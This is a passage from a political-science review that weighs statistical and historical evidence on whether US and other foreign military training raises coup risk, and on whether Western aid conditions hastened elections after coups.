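The evidence is consistent with that view but does little to establish it. It does not include observations of what rulers did with the savings. The average effect could also be close to zero because aid made some rulers safer and others less safe. Adam Casey, interviewed in Democracy Paradox's *Adam Casey on How Military Aid Can Stabilize and Destabilize Foreign Autocrats* (2024), argues that American efforts to strengthen foreign armies during the Cold War led to instability in the longer run. If he is right, a model with a one-year horizon might miss much of the damage.

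Training had no relationship with coups that soldiers did not back, which Savage and Caverley treat as evidence against the norms account. This evidence is weak because soldiers backed 89 percent of the coups in the data, leaving only about 35 others. With so few cases, even a true doubling of the risk could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

### Studies that reached other conclusions

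By contrast, Ruby and Gibler found in 2010 that countries whose officers attended US war colleges had fewer coups. According to Savage and Caverley, Ruby and Gibler counted only students in the two most senior grades of war college training, and the students' own governments had paid for most of the places.

Atkinson's statistical work often appears beside Savage and Caverley's as evidence that training is benign, but she studied armies' refusal to put down popular movements. An army could become more likely both to refuse such an order and to stage a coup, since both require officers willing to act independently of the ruler. Savage and Caverley accept that the two mechanisms may reinforce each other here.

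*Tracking the rise of United States foreign military training* (McLauchlin, Seymour and Boulanger Martel, 2022) is the broadest reanalysis. It introduces IMTAD-USA, a dataset covering 34 US programmes between 1999 and 2016. The CDA Institute (2022), a Canadian defence think tank, gives the dataset's totals as 2,395,272 trainees, $14.8 billion in US spending and another $4.9 billion in training sold by the United States. Iraq and Afghanistan account for more than half of the trainees, and the total without them is 971,054.

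McLauchlin and colleagues repeated the earlier analysis with the wider data. They again found more coups where there was IMET training, but did not find this for US training in general. Ratner points out in *Coup Contagions* that the other programmes without a link include the Regional Centers for Security Studies, which also teach the kind of senior officer who might join a coup.

Some of the same researchers had already urged caution in 2020, after US-trained officers took power in Mali for the second time in eight years. In *Does U.S. military training incubate coups in Africa?*, Seymour and McLauchlin (2020) reported no relationship with coups, even for the programmes most similar to IMET. They also cited researchers at RAND, a US think tank, who doubted that US training explains coups in Africa, and Joyce's dissertation, which found that US training there had on average reduced soldiers'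 involvement in politics.

*Impact of Foreign Military Education and Training on Coups*, a George Mason University dissertation, finds no relationship between IMET and military coup attempts from 1991 to 2012, and argues that researchers on both sides are probably wrong about the present century. It also includes a case study of Jordan.

| Work | Training counted | Coups or related outcome |
|---|---|---|
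| Ruby and Gibler | Senior officers at US war colleges | Fewer coups |
| Savage and Caverley | IMET, alone and with the terrorism fellowships, 1970–2009 | More military-backed coups |
| Joyce | US training in Africa | Less military involvement in politics |
| McLauchlin and colleagues | 34 US programmes, 1999–2016 | More coups with IMET, no overall link |
| *Impact of Foreign Military Education and Training on Coups* | IMET, 1991–2012 | No link |

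### Why the results differ

Some of these findings are compatible. Ruby and Gibler studied senior officers. A brigadier who took thirty years to reach his rank already has a good position under the present system, whereas a captain may see no legal way to get one. Many coup leaders are fairly junior (Sanogo and Camara were both captains), so war college data leave out many of the people who might lead a coup. Training may make junior officers more likely to lead a coup and senior officers less likely.

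States that buy places at US war colleges are richer than those that rely on grants, and richer states have fewer coups anyway. Unless Ruby and Gibler adjusted for wealth very well, some of the apparent benefit of training may come from wealth instead. The same problem affects any total that combines grants with sales. About a quarter of the training in IMTAD-USA, by value, was sold.

The difference between programmes is a bigger problem for Savage and Caverley. They wrote in War on the Rocks that any kind of US military training increases the temptation to stage a coup. They chose to study IMET because it teaches human rights and civilian control, and they expected programmes with less of this teaching to have a stronger relationship with coups. McLauchlin and colleagues' results go against that prediction.

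Savage and Caverley tested a second programme, the terrorism fellowships, only in combination with IMET. The fellowships cover only the last few years of the data, so IMET makes up most of the combined figure. A positive result for the two together doesn't show that the fellowships alone would have produced one.

The human capital account may still hold if prestige matters more than instruction. The Network for Strategic Analysis, in a policy note by the same research group, puts IMET at 14 percent of US spending on foreign training and 11 percent of the people trained. Yet *The Role of U.S. Elite Military Schools in Promoting Intercultural Understanding* (2017) calls it the centrepiece of US exchanges. A year at an American staff college can establish an officer's reputation in a small army. Many US training activities involve a handful of soldiers for only a few days and probably can't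 do the same. Combining millions of such trainees with the IMET students could hide a real effect limited to a few careers.

The Regional Centers do not fit this explanation well, because they too admit senior people and offer useful connections. Assimi Goïta, who led Mali's 2020 coup, had studied at one of them, the Marshall Center in Germany. He had also attended an 18-day seminar in Florida and spent years training alongside US special forces, so his actions cannot be attributed to any single programme.

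Ratner concludes that something about IMET either attracts coup-makers or creates them. Countries with IMET may instead differ from others in some way that the models don't capture. But if IMET's link with coups were just a by-product of poverty or instability, other programmes for poor and unstable countries should also be linked with coups. They aren't, which is modest evidence that IMET itself matters. The evidence is only modest because the IMTAD-USA period is short and a real link in a smaller programme could go undetected.

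Researchers also disagree about whether to analyse the Cold War and later years together. Before 1990 the United States was more willing to tolerate coups by friendly officers. Savage and Caverley include a Cold War variable, which allows the general level of coup risk to differ between the periods but doesn't by itself allow the effect of training to differ. The George Mason dissertation criticises pooling the periods for reasons like this.

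The period can't be the whole explanation. Savage and Caverley say they also found the effect after the Cold War, and their data overlap with the dissertation's from 1991 to 2009. McLauchlin and colleagues found an IMET link too, in data that begin in 1999. So two analyses show a relationship and the third shows none, even though all three cover the same programme in much the same years. Differences in the training records, the control variables or the list of coups must account for at least some of the disagreement.

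The small number of coup attempts probably contributes too. If a study had a quarter as many attempts as Savage and Caverley but the same rates, the 95 percent range for the relative risk would run from about 1.2 to 3.0. Allowing for the clustering of coups and for twenty control variables could push the lower end below 1, and the researcher would then report no significant relationship even though the underlying rates were the same. A null result from a short period is therefore consistent with both a doubling of the risk and no effect.

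The choice of which events to count as coups also matters. Powell and Thyne (2011), whose list is one of the two that Savage and Caverley combine, show that earlier researchers used different definitions. Some counted only coups by the armed forces, while others included civilian groups and mercenaries. Powell and Thyne count attempts by any elite within the state apparatus, and they leave out at least one event because the chief executive stayed in office. Savage and Caverley then had to judge which of the coups with civilian leaders were backed by soldiers. Reasonable people could disagree about a dozen or two of these cases, which is a lot when there are only a few hundred worldwide in forty years.

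None of these datasets covers the recent coups in Africa. Ratner counts six attempted or successful coups there in 2021, and soldiers took power in Burkina Faso the following January. Even IMTAD-USA ends in 2016, and extending it will be hard while the official US training reports for 2021 to 2023 are missing. The George Mason dissertation attributes much of the disagreement in this field to inconsistent data and notes that only the US government can fix the data.

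### Whether training causes the coups

Savage and Caverley found an association. Reading it as cause and effect requires ruling out other explanations, and they anticipated most of the obvious ones.

The researchers think it implausible that the prospect of a coup leads the United States to provide training, because it has rarely wanted coups since the Cold War and has often used its military contacts to argue against them. It suspended its training in Guinea after the 2008 coup, although no law required this when soldiers replaced an autocrat. In 2014 US officials learned that plotters were on their way to overthrow Yahya Jammeh, one of Africa's most repressive rulers, and took steps that allowed Senegal to intercept them.

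This is fairly convincing for recent decades but less so for the Cold War, when Washington sometimes welcomed a coup against an unfriendly government. Savage and Caverley's measure of UN voting is meant to account for that, but it captures only open disagreement between two governments, not a private decision to cultivate an ally's generals because its president looks unreliable. Using the previous year's training figures doesn't help much either, since people can see political trouble coming more than a year ahead.

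The critics' main argument is about which countries the United States chooses to train. Seymour and McLauchlin argue that much training aims to improve relations between soldiers and civilians, so it tends to go to countries that already have coups, such as Mali. In Savage and Caverley's data, by contrast, countries receive more IMET the longer they have gone without a coup, which would make training look safer than it is.

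Both could be right, because the programmes follow different rules. For IMET alone, the evidence favours Savage and Caverley on this point, since they measured the relationship and the critics mostly argue from the programmes' aims. But years without a coup are an imperfect measure of coup risk, because new democracies, which the United States also tends to support, are unusually prone to coups even if their last one was long ago. Savage and Caverley adjust for democracy and the age of the regime, which should remove some of this problem, though it is hard to say how much.

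IMET may also select ambitious men who would have plotted anyway. This can bias a comparison of graduates with other officers, but it distorts country statistics much less. Savage and Caverley point out that, under the country quotas, an army with many ambitious officers doesn't receive more places because of them. If a restless captain would have led a coup whether or not he went to Georgia for infantry training, sending him there doesn't add a coup, and a comparison between countries would find no effect.

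This answer is incomplete because quotas are not assigned at random. An officer corps with political influence might press its government to ask for more places, and a friendly embassy might agree. The quotas would then still reflect selection of countries, through their officers' influence.

Epidemiologists have a simple way of asking how strong a hidden factor would need to be to explain a result away completely. For a relative risk R, the threshold is

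E = R + √(R × (R − 1)).

With R = 2, this gives about 3.4. An unmeasured condition would have to be at least 3.4 times as common in trained country-years as in untrained ones and multiply the risk of a coup by at least 3.4, beyond everything already in the models. If one of these numbers were larger, the other could be smaller. This is a demanding requirement for a single factor because the models already adjust for wealth, war and previous coups, but several weaker factors could meet it together. The calculation also treats the doubling as exact, although it is an estimate.

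The comparison group is also a problem because nearly every eligible country takes part in IMET. Countries outside the program are often too rich to qualify, on bad terms with Washington or being punished for a recent coup. None of these closely resembles an ordinary poor country that sends thirty officers a year, so the comparison depends on the models' assumptions.

A stricter design would compare each country with itself, testing whether coups rose or fell with its number of students when that number changed for reasons unrelated to its politics. Ideally, the change would come from a budget cut in Washington that reduced every country's quota. This comparison would rule out a country's permanent traits, such as its colonial history or its army's traditions, as explanations. Savage and Caverley rely mainly on control variables and matching instead, so a lasting trait that leads to both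 training and coups could still explain their result.

The evidence is good enough to say that countries with IMET had more military-backed coups than otherwise similar countries without it, at least from 1970 to 2009. It makes a causal effect plausible but doesn't prove one. It gives little support to the claim that US military training as a whole causes coups.

### Training by other states

Almost all of these estimates treat a country as untrained if the United States didn't train its soldiers, even though many such countries received training from other countries. Soviet clients during the Cold War are the clearest example, and France still had more than a dozen military schools in Africa in the late 2010s.

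If training by any foreign power raises the risk of a coup, the supposedly untrained group includes countries at higher risk, and the doubling understates the effect of training. If Soviet training made armies more loyal to their rulers, the doubling overstates the danger of training in general, because it partly measures the difference between two kinds of training.

Savage and Caverley had no data on other states' military assistance. They used each country's total foreign aid as a stand-in, assuming that donors who give more aid also give more training. That may hold for France or Britain, but total aid seems a poor guide to training by states that train foreign officers without giving much development aid.

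Individual careers show how hard it is to tell whether foreign training influenced coup leaders. Besides Goïta, two other leaders of Mali's 2020 coup, Malick Diaw and Sadio Camara, had reportedly been at a military college in Moscow until days before it, and German officials acknowledged that several plotters had trained in Germany and France. Seymour and McLauchlin take this as a sign of how common foreign courses have become. In an army where nearly every promising officer trains abroad, nearly every coup leader will have trained abroad too, whether or not the courses influenced him.

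Savage extends the warning to European governments. His example is Guinea's "German coup", and he adds that the man who later replaced Camara was a French-trained paratrooper. The argument is reasonable if the mechanism is human capital, which doesn't depend on the teacher's nationality, but the evidence for it is still American numbers and a striking anecdote.

Chinese training may now be the most important gap in these statistics. According to Small Wars Journal, China offers African officers intermediate courses, senior courses and master's degrees, so it competes directly with IMET for the same people. Comparing the two would be a useful test because Chinese instructors have no reason to teach that soldiers should obey elected civilians. If coups increased just as much after Chinese courses, the more likely cause would be the skill and prestige that officers gain from training. If coups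 increased only after American courses, the more likely cause would be what Americans teach about the military profession or the kinds of countries they choose.

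## Country statistics on aid and elections after coups

The training statistics concern whether soldiers attempt a coup, while Goemans and Marinov measure how long a country takes to hold a competitive election after a successful one. The British Journal of Political Science published the final version of their study, *Coups and Democracy*, in 2014. Its main findings are that most coups after 1991 led to competitive elections and that the countries most dependent on Western aid were the first to hold them.

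The detailed figures below come from the 2011 working paper, which also sets out the two-stage model. The paper was still a draft, with placeholders for a matching analysis and a joint estimate of the two stages, so some numbers may have changed before publication.

### How the pattern reversed

Goemans and Marinov identified 233 successful coups between 1960 and 2004 using Archigos, a database of political leaders in 164 countries. They counted changes of leader that broke the country's rules and involved force or the threat of it. Their list leaves out failed coups, but it is broader than most because it includes takeovers by rebels, such as Idriss Déby's in Chad. Its correlation with other researchers' lists ranges from 65 to 82 percent, so whether a fair number of cases count as coups depends on the definition.

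They then matched the coups to a dataset of national elections. A "coup spell" starts in the year of a coup and ends when the country holds a competitive election. If another coup comes first, the count of years starts again. Counting only the last coup in any year leaves 210 spells. These lasted eight years on average, though Libya's had reached 36.

| Period of coup | Coup spells | Competitive election within five years |
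|---|---|---|
| 1960–1990 | 167 | 25% |
| 1991–2004 | 43 | 74% |

The later figure is based on only about 32 coups, but the difference is too large to be explained by chance. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 60 to 85 percent. One note in the working paper gives 2001 instead of 2004 as the end of the calculation. If the later date is right, some of the last juntas may not have had their full five years when the data ended, and 74 percent is slightly too low.

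### What aid dependence adds

The table above doesn't show whether donors contributed to the change. To test this, Goemans and Marinov ran a logistic regression in which each row is one year of a coup spell and the outcome is whether the country held a competitive election that year. They measured the country's dependence on Western aid in the previous year, and ran the model separately for the years before and after the Cold War ended.

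| Variable | 1960–1990 | 1991–2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Aid dependence | −0.25 (1.70) | 2.71 (0.84) |
| Former French colony | −0.78 (0.45) | 0.92 (0.32) |
| Soldiers led the coup | −1.55 (0.45) | −0.45 (0.35) |
| Economic growth | −1.82 (1.46) | 5.16 (1.67) |
| Years since the coup | −0.12 (0.03) | −0.06 (0.02) |
| Country-years | 984 | 301 |

The numbers in parentheses are standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate. A coefficient that is at least about twice its standard error is statistically significant by the usual test. The model also includes income per head and whether the country was an electoral democracy before the coup, but neither was significant in either period.

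In the later period, each additional ten percentage points of GDP in aid multiplied the odds of an election that year by about 1.3. Goemans and Marinov convert the coefficient into a yearly probability of 0.12 for a country with low aid dependence and 0.30 for one with high dependence. If the yearly chance p stays the same, the chance of at least one election within five years is

1 − (1 − p)⁵,

which gives about 47 percent with low dependence and 83 percent with high dependence. The 95 percent ranges are wide, at roughly 34 to 61 percent and 65 to 93 percent.

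The yearly chance falls the longer a junta stays in power. The two probabilities describe a country at the average time since its coup, which is 7.5 years in the whole dataset. Counting from the coup instead, and letting the yearly chance fall at the estimated rate, gives about 58 and 90 percent. This narrows the gap between countries with low and high dependence from 36 points to 32.

A bigger problem is that Goemans and Marinov define "low" and "high" aid dependence as two standard deviations below and above the average. In the dataset as a whole, the average is 9.3 percent of GDP and the standard deviation is 12.8 points, so aid would be below zero in the low case and about 35 percent of GDP in the high case.

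A more ordinary comparison is between a country with no aid and one whose aid is worth 20 percent of GDP. If the first has a yearly chance of 15 percent (an invented figure), the coefficient implies about 23 percent for the second. Over five years, the chances are 56 and 73 percent. The difference is still considerable, but about half as large as in the headline comparison.

### How firm the contrast between periods is

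Goemans and Marinov's argument depends on aid having mattered after the Cold War but not before. Their estimate for the earlier period is close to zero, but its 95 percent range runs from −3.6 to 3.1, which includes the later estimate of 2.71. The data therefore can't rule out that aid dependence had the same effect in both periods.

The two coefficients differ by 2.96. If the two samples are independent, the standard error of that difference is about 1.9, so a gap this large would occur by chance roughly one time in eight even if nothing had changed. The evidence that aid dependence went with faster elections in the 1990s is reasonably good, but the evidence that this was new is weaker than the two columns suggest.

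The later sample is also small. It has 301 country-years from 46 countries, and the working paper's tallies of post-Cold War elections after coups range from 29 to 39, depending on what is counted. Seven variables are a lot to estimate from so few elections, and a handful of countries that happened to be both poor and quick to hold elections could account for much of the result.

Goemans and Marinov also find that countries with faster economic growth were more likely to hold elections after 1991, which they call puzzling. A junta should find it easier to do without elections when the economy is doing well. The effect may be real but not yet explained, or the sample may be too small to support every coefficient in the column.

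### Whether donors and voters got anything for it

Conditions on aid can't have much influence if donors don't enforce them. Goemans and Marinov compared each country's aid in the year of its coup with its aid the year before. Across 150 coups before 1991, aid did not change on average, but Western aid fell by 20 percent after 35 later coups. Both the fall and the difference between the periods were statistically significant. Juntas that held competitive elections had a much better chance of regaining their earlier level of aid.

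The 20 percent drop probably understates the penalty in some cases, because a country that had a coup in November had already received most of that year's aid. But Western aid budgets shrank for much of the 1990s, so aid to some of these countries would have fallen anyway. The average doesn't show how donors treated any particular junta, since a 20 percent drop could mean a modest cut everywhere or a complete suspension in a few countries.

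Elections after coups often removed the sitting leader, who lost office in 62 percent of 55 contests during the Cold War and 51 percent of 33 after it. Such elections were far more common after the Cold War, and observers judged 82 percent of the 39 contests in the later group free of serious fraud. Coup leaders were usually out of power after these elections in both periods, so donors seem to have obtained more elections without a large fall in their quality, at least on these rough measures.

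### The end of the Cold War as an experiment

Aid dependence might be correlated with elections after coups for many reasons, so Goemans and Marinov look for a change in donors' behaviour that post-coup governments didn't cause. The collapse of the Soviet Union fits well because it freed Western governments to insist on elections and had little to do with whether soldiers in Niger or Lesotho wanted them. If aid dependence began to matter only after the collapse, donors' new conditions are a natural explanation.

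The effect of aid conditions is hard to isolate because so much else changed at the same time. Goemans explained in Good Authority that Soviet money, a major source of aid to poor countries, more or less vanished overnight. That would have given Western aid more influence even if Western governments had not changed their demands. Election monitoring also expanded rapidly. France changed how it dealt with its former colonies, which had held elections after coups no faster than other countries but began holding them considerably faster. Goemans and Marinov suspect that the cause was economic pressure from France, and perhaps the possibility that French troops would intervene.

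The link between aid dependence and elections after coups within the later period could reflect other changes that particularly affected aid-dependent countries. A change that affected every country equally wouldn't produce this link. Many aid-dependent countries are in sub-Saharan Africa, where multi-party elections spread quickly in the early 1990s, including in countries that hadn't had a recent coup. The regression doesn't control for region, neighbouring democracies or protest. A useful check would compare aid-dependent countries after coups with equally dependent dictatorships that hadn't had one. If both groups moved to elections at the same speed, donors might still deserve credit, but the response would not be specific to coups.

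Goemans and Marinov also concede that 1991 is a crude dividing line, because US policy began to turn against coups in the 1980s, especially in the Americas. This should make the two periods look more alike than they were, so their estimate of the difference is probably too small.

The regression ends in 2001 to exclude the effects of the September 11 attacks and of China's growing presence in poor countries. This makes the test cleaner, but it also means the estimate comes from the ten years in which Western donors had the fewest competitors. After Egypt's 2013 coup, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states offered about $12 billion, according to a 2016 post on the Oxford University Press blog. A government with that much outside support has much less to fear from a suspension of Western aid.

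### Do the conditions also prevent coups?

Goemans and Marinov's model also implies that conditions deter coups. The regression on elections can't test this, because every country in it has already had a coup.

Their main evidence is the falling number of coups. The 210 spells average about 5.4 a year up to 1990 and 3.1 a year from 1991 to 2004. Every year from 1960 to 1990 had at least one successful coup, whereas some later years had none, and Goemans reports a statistical break in the series after 1992. However, the decline had other possible causes. Coups were most frequent between 1960 and 1980, so some of the decline came before the new conditions. Goemans and Marinov mention rising incomes and more professional armies, and supporters of foreign military training would credit that training for the increased professionalism.

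The working paper includes a more direct test, a regression of whether a country had a coup in a given year. If the threat of losing aid deters plotters, countries that depend on aid should have had fewer coups after 1991, other things equal. The coefficient is 0.92 with a standard error of 1.88, which is far from statistically significant. The result isn't evidence for or against deterrence, because the 95 percent range is wide. Each additional ten percentage points of GDP in aid could have cut the odds of a coup by about a quarter or raised them by more than half.

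Another row of the same table gives more support to the deterrence claim, though Goemans and Marinov say little about it. Before 1991, electoral democracies had about the same risk of a coup as similar dictatorships. After 1991, their odds were about a sixth as high. The model implies roughly this result, since a new election offers little to a plotter who has just removed an elected government. But elected governments may also have become safer because their citizens valued them more, or because soldiers could no longer use fighting communism as an excuse, so the result is only suggestive.

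These figures count only successful coups, while deterrence is about attempts. Successful coups would also become less common if plotters tried as often as before but failed more often, perhaps because other soldiers didn't want to join a junta that would lose its aid. Distinguishing fewer attempts from more failures requires a list that includes failed coups, such as Powell and Thyne's.

Research on democracy clauses offers some additional support. These clauses in regional treaties allow members to suspend or punish a government that takes power unconstitutionally. Powell and Chacha (2016) review this work in *Economic interdependence and post-coup democratization*. Wobig concludes from a global study that the clauses helped reduce the number of coups after the Cold War, and Souaré argues that the African Union's penalties have shortened the time that coup-makers stay in power. These rules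 fit the deterrence argument better than aid does, because a plotter can read them in advance. But governments choose whether to sign, and a country whose army already accepts elections loses nothing by joining, so signatories might have had fewer coups than other countries even without the clause.

### From an election to a democracy

A competitive election is a fairly weak test of democratization after a coup. The junta that took power in Mauritania in 2005 held one that a civilian won, but soldiers removed him the year after the election. This counts as an election under Goemans and Marinov's approach, but Powell and Chacha don't count it as democratization because they ask whether a country is still a democracy three years after the coup.

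Powell and Chacha found that between 16 and 25 percent of countries were democracies five years after a coup, depending on which of four ways they used to classify governments. *Good coup, bad coup* (2015), a Predictive Heuristics blog post about forecasting, compares the type of government before each of 227 successful coups with the type two years later. The most common result, in 41 percent of cases, was no change. Both sources include Cold War coups, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the 74 percent that held elections after 1991, but they suggest that many of those elections didn't lead to lasting democracy.

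Researchers disagree about whether coups help bring democracy. Powell and Chacha report that Thyne and Powell found dictatorships with a recent coup about twice as likely to democratize as those without one. Derpanopoulos, Frantz, Geddes and Wright were much less hopeful in *Are coups good for democracy?* (2016), pointing out that a coup against a dictator can leave the regime in place under a new leader. Writing for general readers, the same four researchers said that coups occasionally bring democracy but more often start new dictatorships, with more human rights violations.

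These findings are less contradictory than they sound. If an ordinary dictatorship had a 2 percent chance of becoming a democracy in any year, and a coup doubled this to 4 percent, about 18 percent of the countries with coups would democratize within five years, compared with 10 percent of the others. A donor deciding how to react to a junta would need to know both that coups made democracy more likely and that more than four-fifths of them were still followed by some form of dictatorship.

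Part of the disagreement is about statistical method. Miller reanalysed the evidence in 2016 and concluded that coups do make democracy more likely. Derpanopoulos and colleagues replied that he was repeating results from their own appendix, and that his conclusion differed from theirs because of the choice of fixed effects. A fixed effect removes whatever is permanent about a case, so the researcher compares the case only with itself.

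Country fixed effects compare the years after a coup in Nigeria, for example, with all of Nigeria's other years under dictators. Regime-case fixed effects compare only years within a single dictatorship. This is stricter, because one of Nigeria's dictatorships may have been far more open to reform than the next. But a coup that founds a new dictatorship also starts a new case, so the comparison excludes the years before the coup. Neither method is clearly right. If an effect depends this much on which dictatorships a researcher treats as the same one, it probably isn't very robust.

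None of this directly contradicts Goemans and Marinov, who claim only that elections became more common. Insisting on an election may be good policy even if the chance of lasting democracy is one in four, but a donor who assumes the election has solved the problem will usually be wrong.

### Trade and protest as rival explanations

Powell and Chacha argue that a junta may give up power even if no donor demands it. Coups frighten investors and trading partners, and soldiers are seldom good at running a complicated economy. In Côte d'Ivoire, which had a coup in 1999, income per head fell by about 17 percent between 1998 and 2000. Officers in a country that trades a lot have more to lose from such a decline, so they have more reason to restore civilian rule quickly.

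They tested the idea on 148 successful coups in dictatorships between 1950 and 2010. As trade rises from the 20th to the 80th percentile, the predicted chance that the country is a democracy three years after the coup rises from 9 to 45 percent. They found similar patterns for export variety and for trust in banks and contracts, but private investment had no significant effect. On one measure, based on life insurance, the probability rises from 7 percent to over 90, an effect that is hard to take literally in so small a sample.

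Powell and Chacha present their trade result as an effect of trade dependence, but their variable is the total value of imports and exports, so a large country with a fairly closed economy can score higher than a small one that depends on trade. They adjust for income per head but not for the size of the economy or for aid. The study therefore gives a plausible reason why richer juntas might hold elections, but it doesn't show that trade matters more than aid or that the aid result is wrong. The two results could each hold for different countries, since few states depend heavily on aid and also have large, complex economies.

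Protest is a more serious rival explanation because it can affect the same countries in the same years. Coups often come during or soon after mass demonstrations. About 13 percent of coup attempts since 1950 fell in the same calendar year as a large non-violent campaign against the regime, and about 40 percent came within four years of one. Countries tend to become more democratic after a coup when there has been such a campaign, while a successful coup without one tends to make a country more autocratic.

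Mali's 1991 coup shows how protest could confound the aid result. The army removed a government that had fired at protesters who wanted reform, and the new rulers then held competitive elections. Mali was also heavily dependent on aid. If countries that depended more on aid also had more protest, a regression without a variable for protest would attribute any effect of protest to aid dependence. Aid and protest could also have worked together, because rulers who cancelled an election might have both lost aid and faced dangerous protests. Adding protest to Goemans and Marinov's regression would be an obvious next step, although 301 country-years may be too few to separate its effect from that of aid.

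### Economic conditions and the recent coups

Conditions on budgets may have the opposite effect on coup risk from conditions on elections, because austerity can leave the officers who might overthrow the government worse off. In the two-stage model, a plotter then gives up less by acting. The political scientist Brett Casper has linked IMF programmes to a higher risk of coups.

LSE's *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, written by a group of master's students, describes how an IMF programme might contribute to a coup. In their scenario, a government's revenue collapses, and it can no longer afford the salaries and favours that kept officers loyal. The IMF then offers help on condition that the government spends less. Soldiers who already feel neglected conclude that a new leader might treat them better. The students list participation in an IMF programme, falling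 revenue and changes in military spending among the early warnings of a coup.

The students don't give a separate estimate for IMF programmes, and a programme could help predict coups without causing them. Governments usually go to the IMF because they are already in trouble. To show that the conditions themselves add risk, a researcher would have to compare governments in equally bad crises with and without a programme. The students also found that growth, inflation and poverty were weak predictors on their own. Military influence over the government was more than six times as important as the next variable, and a coup in the past five years was associated with an increase of about ten percentage points in predicted risk.

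The LSE data cover 150 countries from 1980 to 2024, so they include the coups in Africa since 2020. The model gave Burkina Faso a high risk for 2022, partly because nine of the ten past cases that most resembled it had ended in coups. But the students define a coup more broadly than usual, counting the 2021 attack on the US Capitol and the 2023 storming of government buildings in Brazil among the events their models failed to predict.

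The LSE project also predicts coups but does not estimate what juntas do afterwards. Goemans and Marinov's regression on elections uses data up to 2001, and Powell and Chacha's data end in 2010, so both stop well before Mali's 2020 coup. Using the estimate from the 1990s to predict how soon newer juntas will hold elections assumes that Western aid is as hard to replace now as it was then.

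## Course records, surveys and histories of foreign-trained soldiers

Country statistics on training count a lieutenant who learned to repair radios and a colonel who learned to pacify a rebellious province as two trainees, although they may pose very different political risks when they return home. Some researchers have therefore sorted trainees by course, and others have surveyed soldiers about their views. Histories of individual coup plots add details missing from the statistics, such as how a particular officer used what he gained abroad.

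### Why governments used the School of the Americas

The best course records come from the School of the Americas, a US Army academy that taught Latin American soldiers in Spanish. It opened in the Panama Canal Zone in 1946 and trained more than 57,000 soldiers during the Cold War. Courses lasted 2 to 49 weeks, and the United States paid for tuition and lodging. According to Scharpf, School of the Americas Watch, a group that campaigns against the school, counted at least 11 countries out of 33 in which graduates took part in coups.

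Scharpf tested his two-step explanation of why governments kept sending soldiers, in which diplomacy determines whether they send anyone and threats determine how many, on more than 60,700 records of course attendance from 1946 to 2004. Governments that voted more like the United States at the UN were more likely to send anyone. Among those that did, a guerrilla attack was followed by almost 60 additional course places the next year. His coefficient implies about 2.4 times the usual number of places. Strikes, riots, demonstrations and wars with other states made no clear difference.

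Attendance also jumped just after soldiers replaced a democracy with a military regime. In Brazil, where the army ruled from 1964 to 1985, almost every new president sent soldiers to the school soon after taking office, though the regime was firmly pro-American throughout. Scharpf interprets both patterns as attempts to reassure Washington. Since generals sent more students after taking power, a correlation between attendance and military rule would not by itself show that the courses had any political effect.

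### Counterinsurgency and conventional courses

Scharpf and Savage tried to avoid this problem by using a change in what the school taught. After Fidel Castro's guerrillas took power in Cuba in 1959, a generation of US policymakers worked to prevent a second Cuba, as Lauderback describes in *The U.S. Army School of the Americas*. The school turned towards internal security, and by 1964 it was teaching every aspect of guerrilla warfare and how to defeat it. This change is useful to researchers because it came from Washington's alarm about Cuba rather than from Peruvian or Bolivian officers wanting a bigger role in politics.

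Using data on 22,000 course attendances, Scharpf and Savage found that counterinsurgency courses increased soldiers' influence over politics, while courses in conventional warfare stabilised civilian control.

The outcome in this study is political influence rather than coups. Savage gives some examples in an article for Cantin (2022), *The Promises and Pitfalls of Foreign Military Training*, a collection on what the research means for Canada's armed forces. Officers might take political posts or informally shape policy outside their expertise. An army can gain such influence without a coup, and a failed coup by a few lieutenants might reduce it. The finding therefore doesn't establish that counterinsurgency courses cause coups.

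Savage's explanation is that the two kinds of course direct an officer's attention to different enemies. Conventional training prepares him to fight a foreign army, which is a fairly well-defined job. Counterinsurgency training teaches him that the threat is at home, and that part of the answer is "civic action", meaning development work that the army leads. An officer who spends his days building roads because the government hasn't built them will probably come to think the government is doing its job badly.

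This counts against a simple version of the human capital account. If any increase in military competence gave soldiers more power over civilians, conventional courses should have increased their influence too. An officer's everyday influence seems to have depended more on what he learned to regard as his job than on how good he became at it. The human capital account could still be right about coups, because a conventional course might make an officer less interested in politics but better able to carry one out.

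The Cuban Revolution is an imperfect experiment for measuring the effect of the school's new courses. It also encouraged guerrillas across Latin America, and frightened governments might have given their armies a larger role at home even without the courses. Scharpf found that governments facing isolated guerrilla attacks asked for more counterinsurgency training, so the same attacks could explain both the courses and the armies' influence.

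Another of his results weakens this explanation. Once an insurgency had grown into a full war, governments mostly enrolled soldiers in conventional courses, which are more useful against a strong rebel army. If internal conflict explained the whole pattern, conventional courses should also have been associated with more military influence, since armies tend to gain power during civil wars. Scharpf and Savage instead found that these courses were associated with less military influence.

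*Soft Training, Hard Repression*, a working paper by Romero and Martin, follows the school's graduates into their later commands. Where armies posted these commanders was close to accidental, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the commander from that of the place. Commanders who had trained at the school eroded democratic institutions and increased operations against civilians, including forced disappearances, but did no better against armed groups. The school's declassified manuals contain no explicit instruction to target civilians, but Romero and Martin argue that the manuals blurred the line between fighting insurgents and controlling the population.

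Their finding on effectiveness is in tension with Scharpf's finding that countries with more counterinsurgency courses were less likely to see scattered attacks grow into a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Scharpf presents this as suggestive, and the two results are about different things. A country might avoid a large war even though its US-trained commanders performed no better than their colleagues. It might also avoid one through repression, which would be a success only by a very narrow military standard.

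Carla Martinez Machain, writing in Cantin's collection, reports that US training was associated with less repression by the recipient's armed forces only when it dealt directly with human rights and the United States kept up the monitoring and pressure afterwards. She gives the example of Colombia, where American officers worked with the army to reduce its abuses, although some of the abuse then shifted to paramilitary groups.

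### Teaching soldiers two rules that conflict

Liberian soldiers had to choose between respecting human rights and obeying a civilian leader in April 1979, when President William Tolbert ordered them to fire on a crowd protesting a proposed rise in the price of rice. By then the United States had been training Liberia's army for 18 years. The soldiers obeyed, and more than 40 people died. Joyce describes how the order left resentment that contributed to the bloody coup the following year.

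*Soldiers' Dilemma* (Joyce 2022) used a survey experiment in the Armed Forces of Liberia to test how soldiers respond to this kind of conflict. The United States rebuilt this army from scratch after the civil war ended in 2003 and heavily emphasised both rules, so if training can instil liberal norms anywhere, it should have done so there. In the experiment, soldiers heard about a political leader who orders the army to put down protests by force. Joyce also interviewed more than 30 US officials, trainers and Liberian officers.

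Without the scenario, soldiers with more US training expressed the strongest support for human rights and democracy. This is some of the better evidence for the norms account, and it suggests that short courses can change what soldiers believe.

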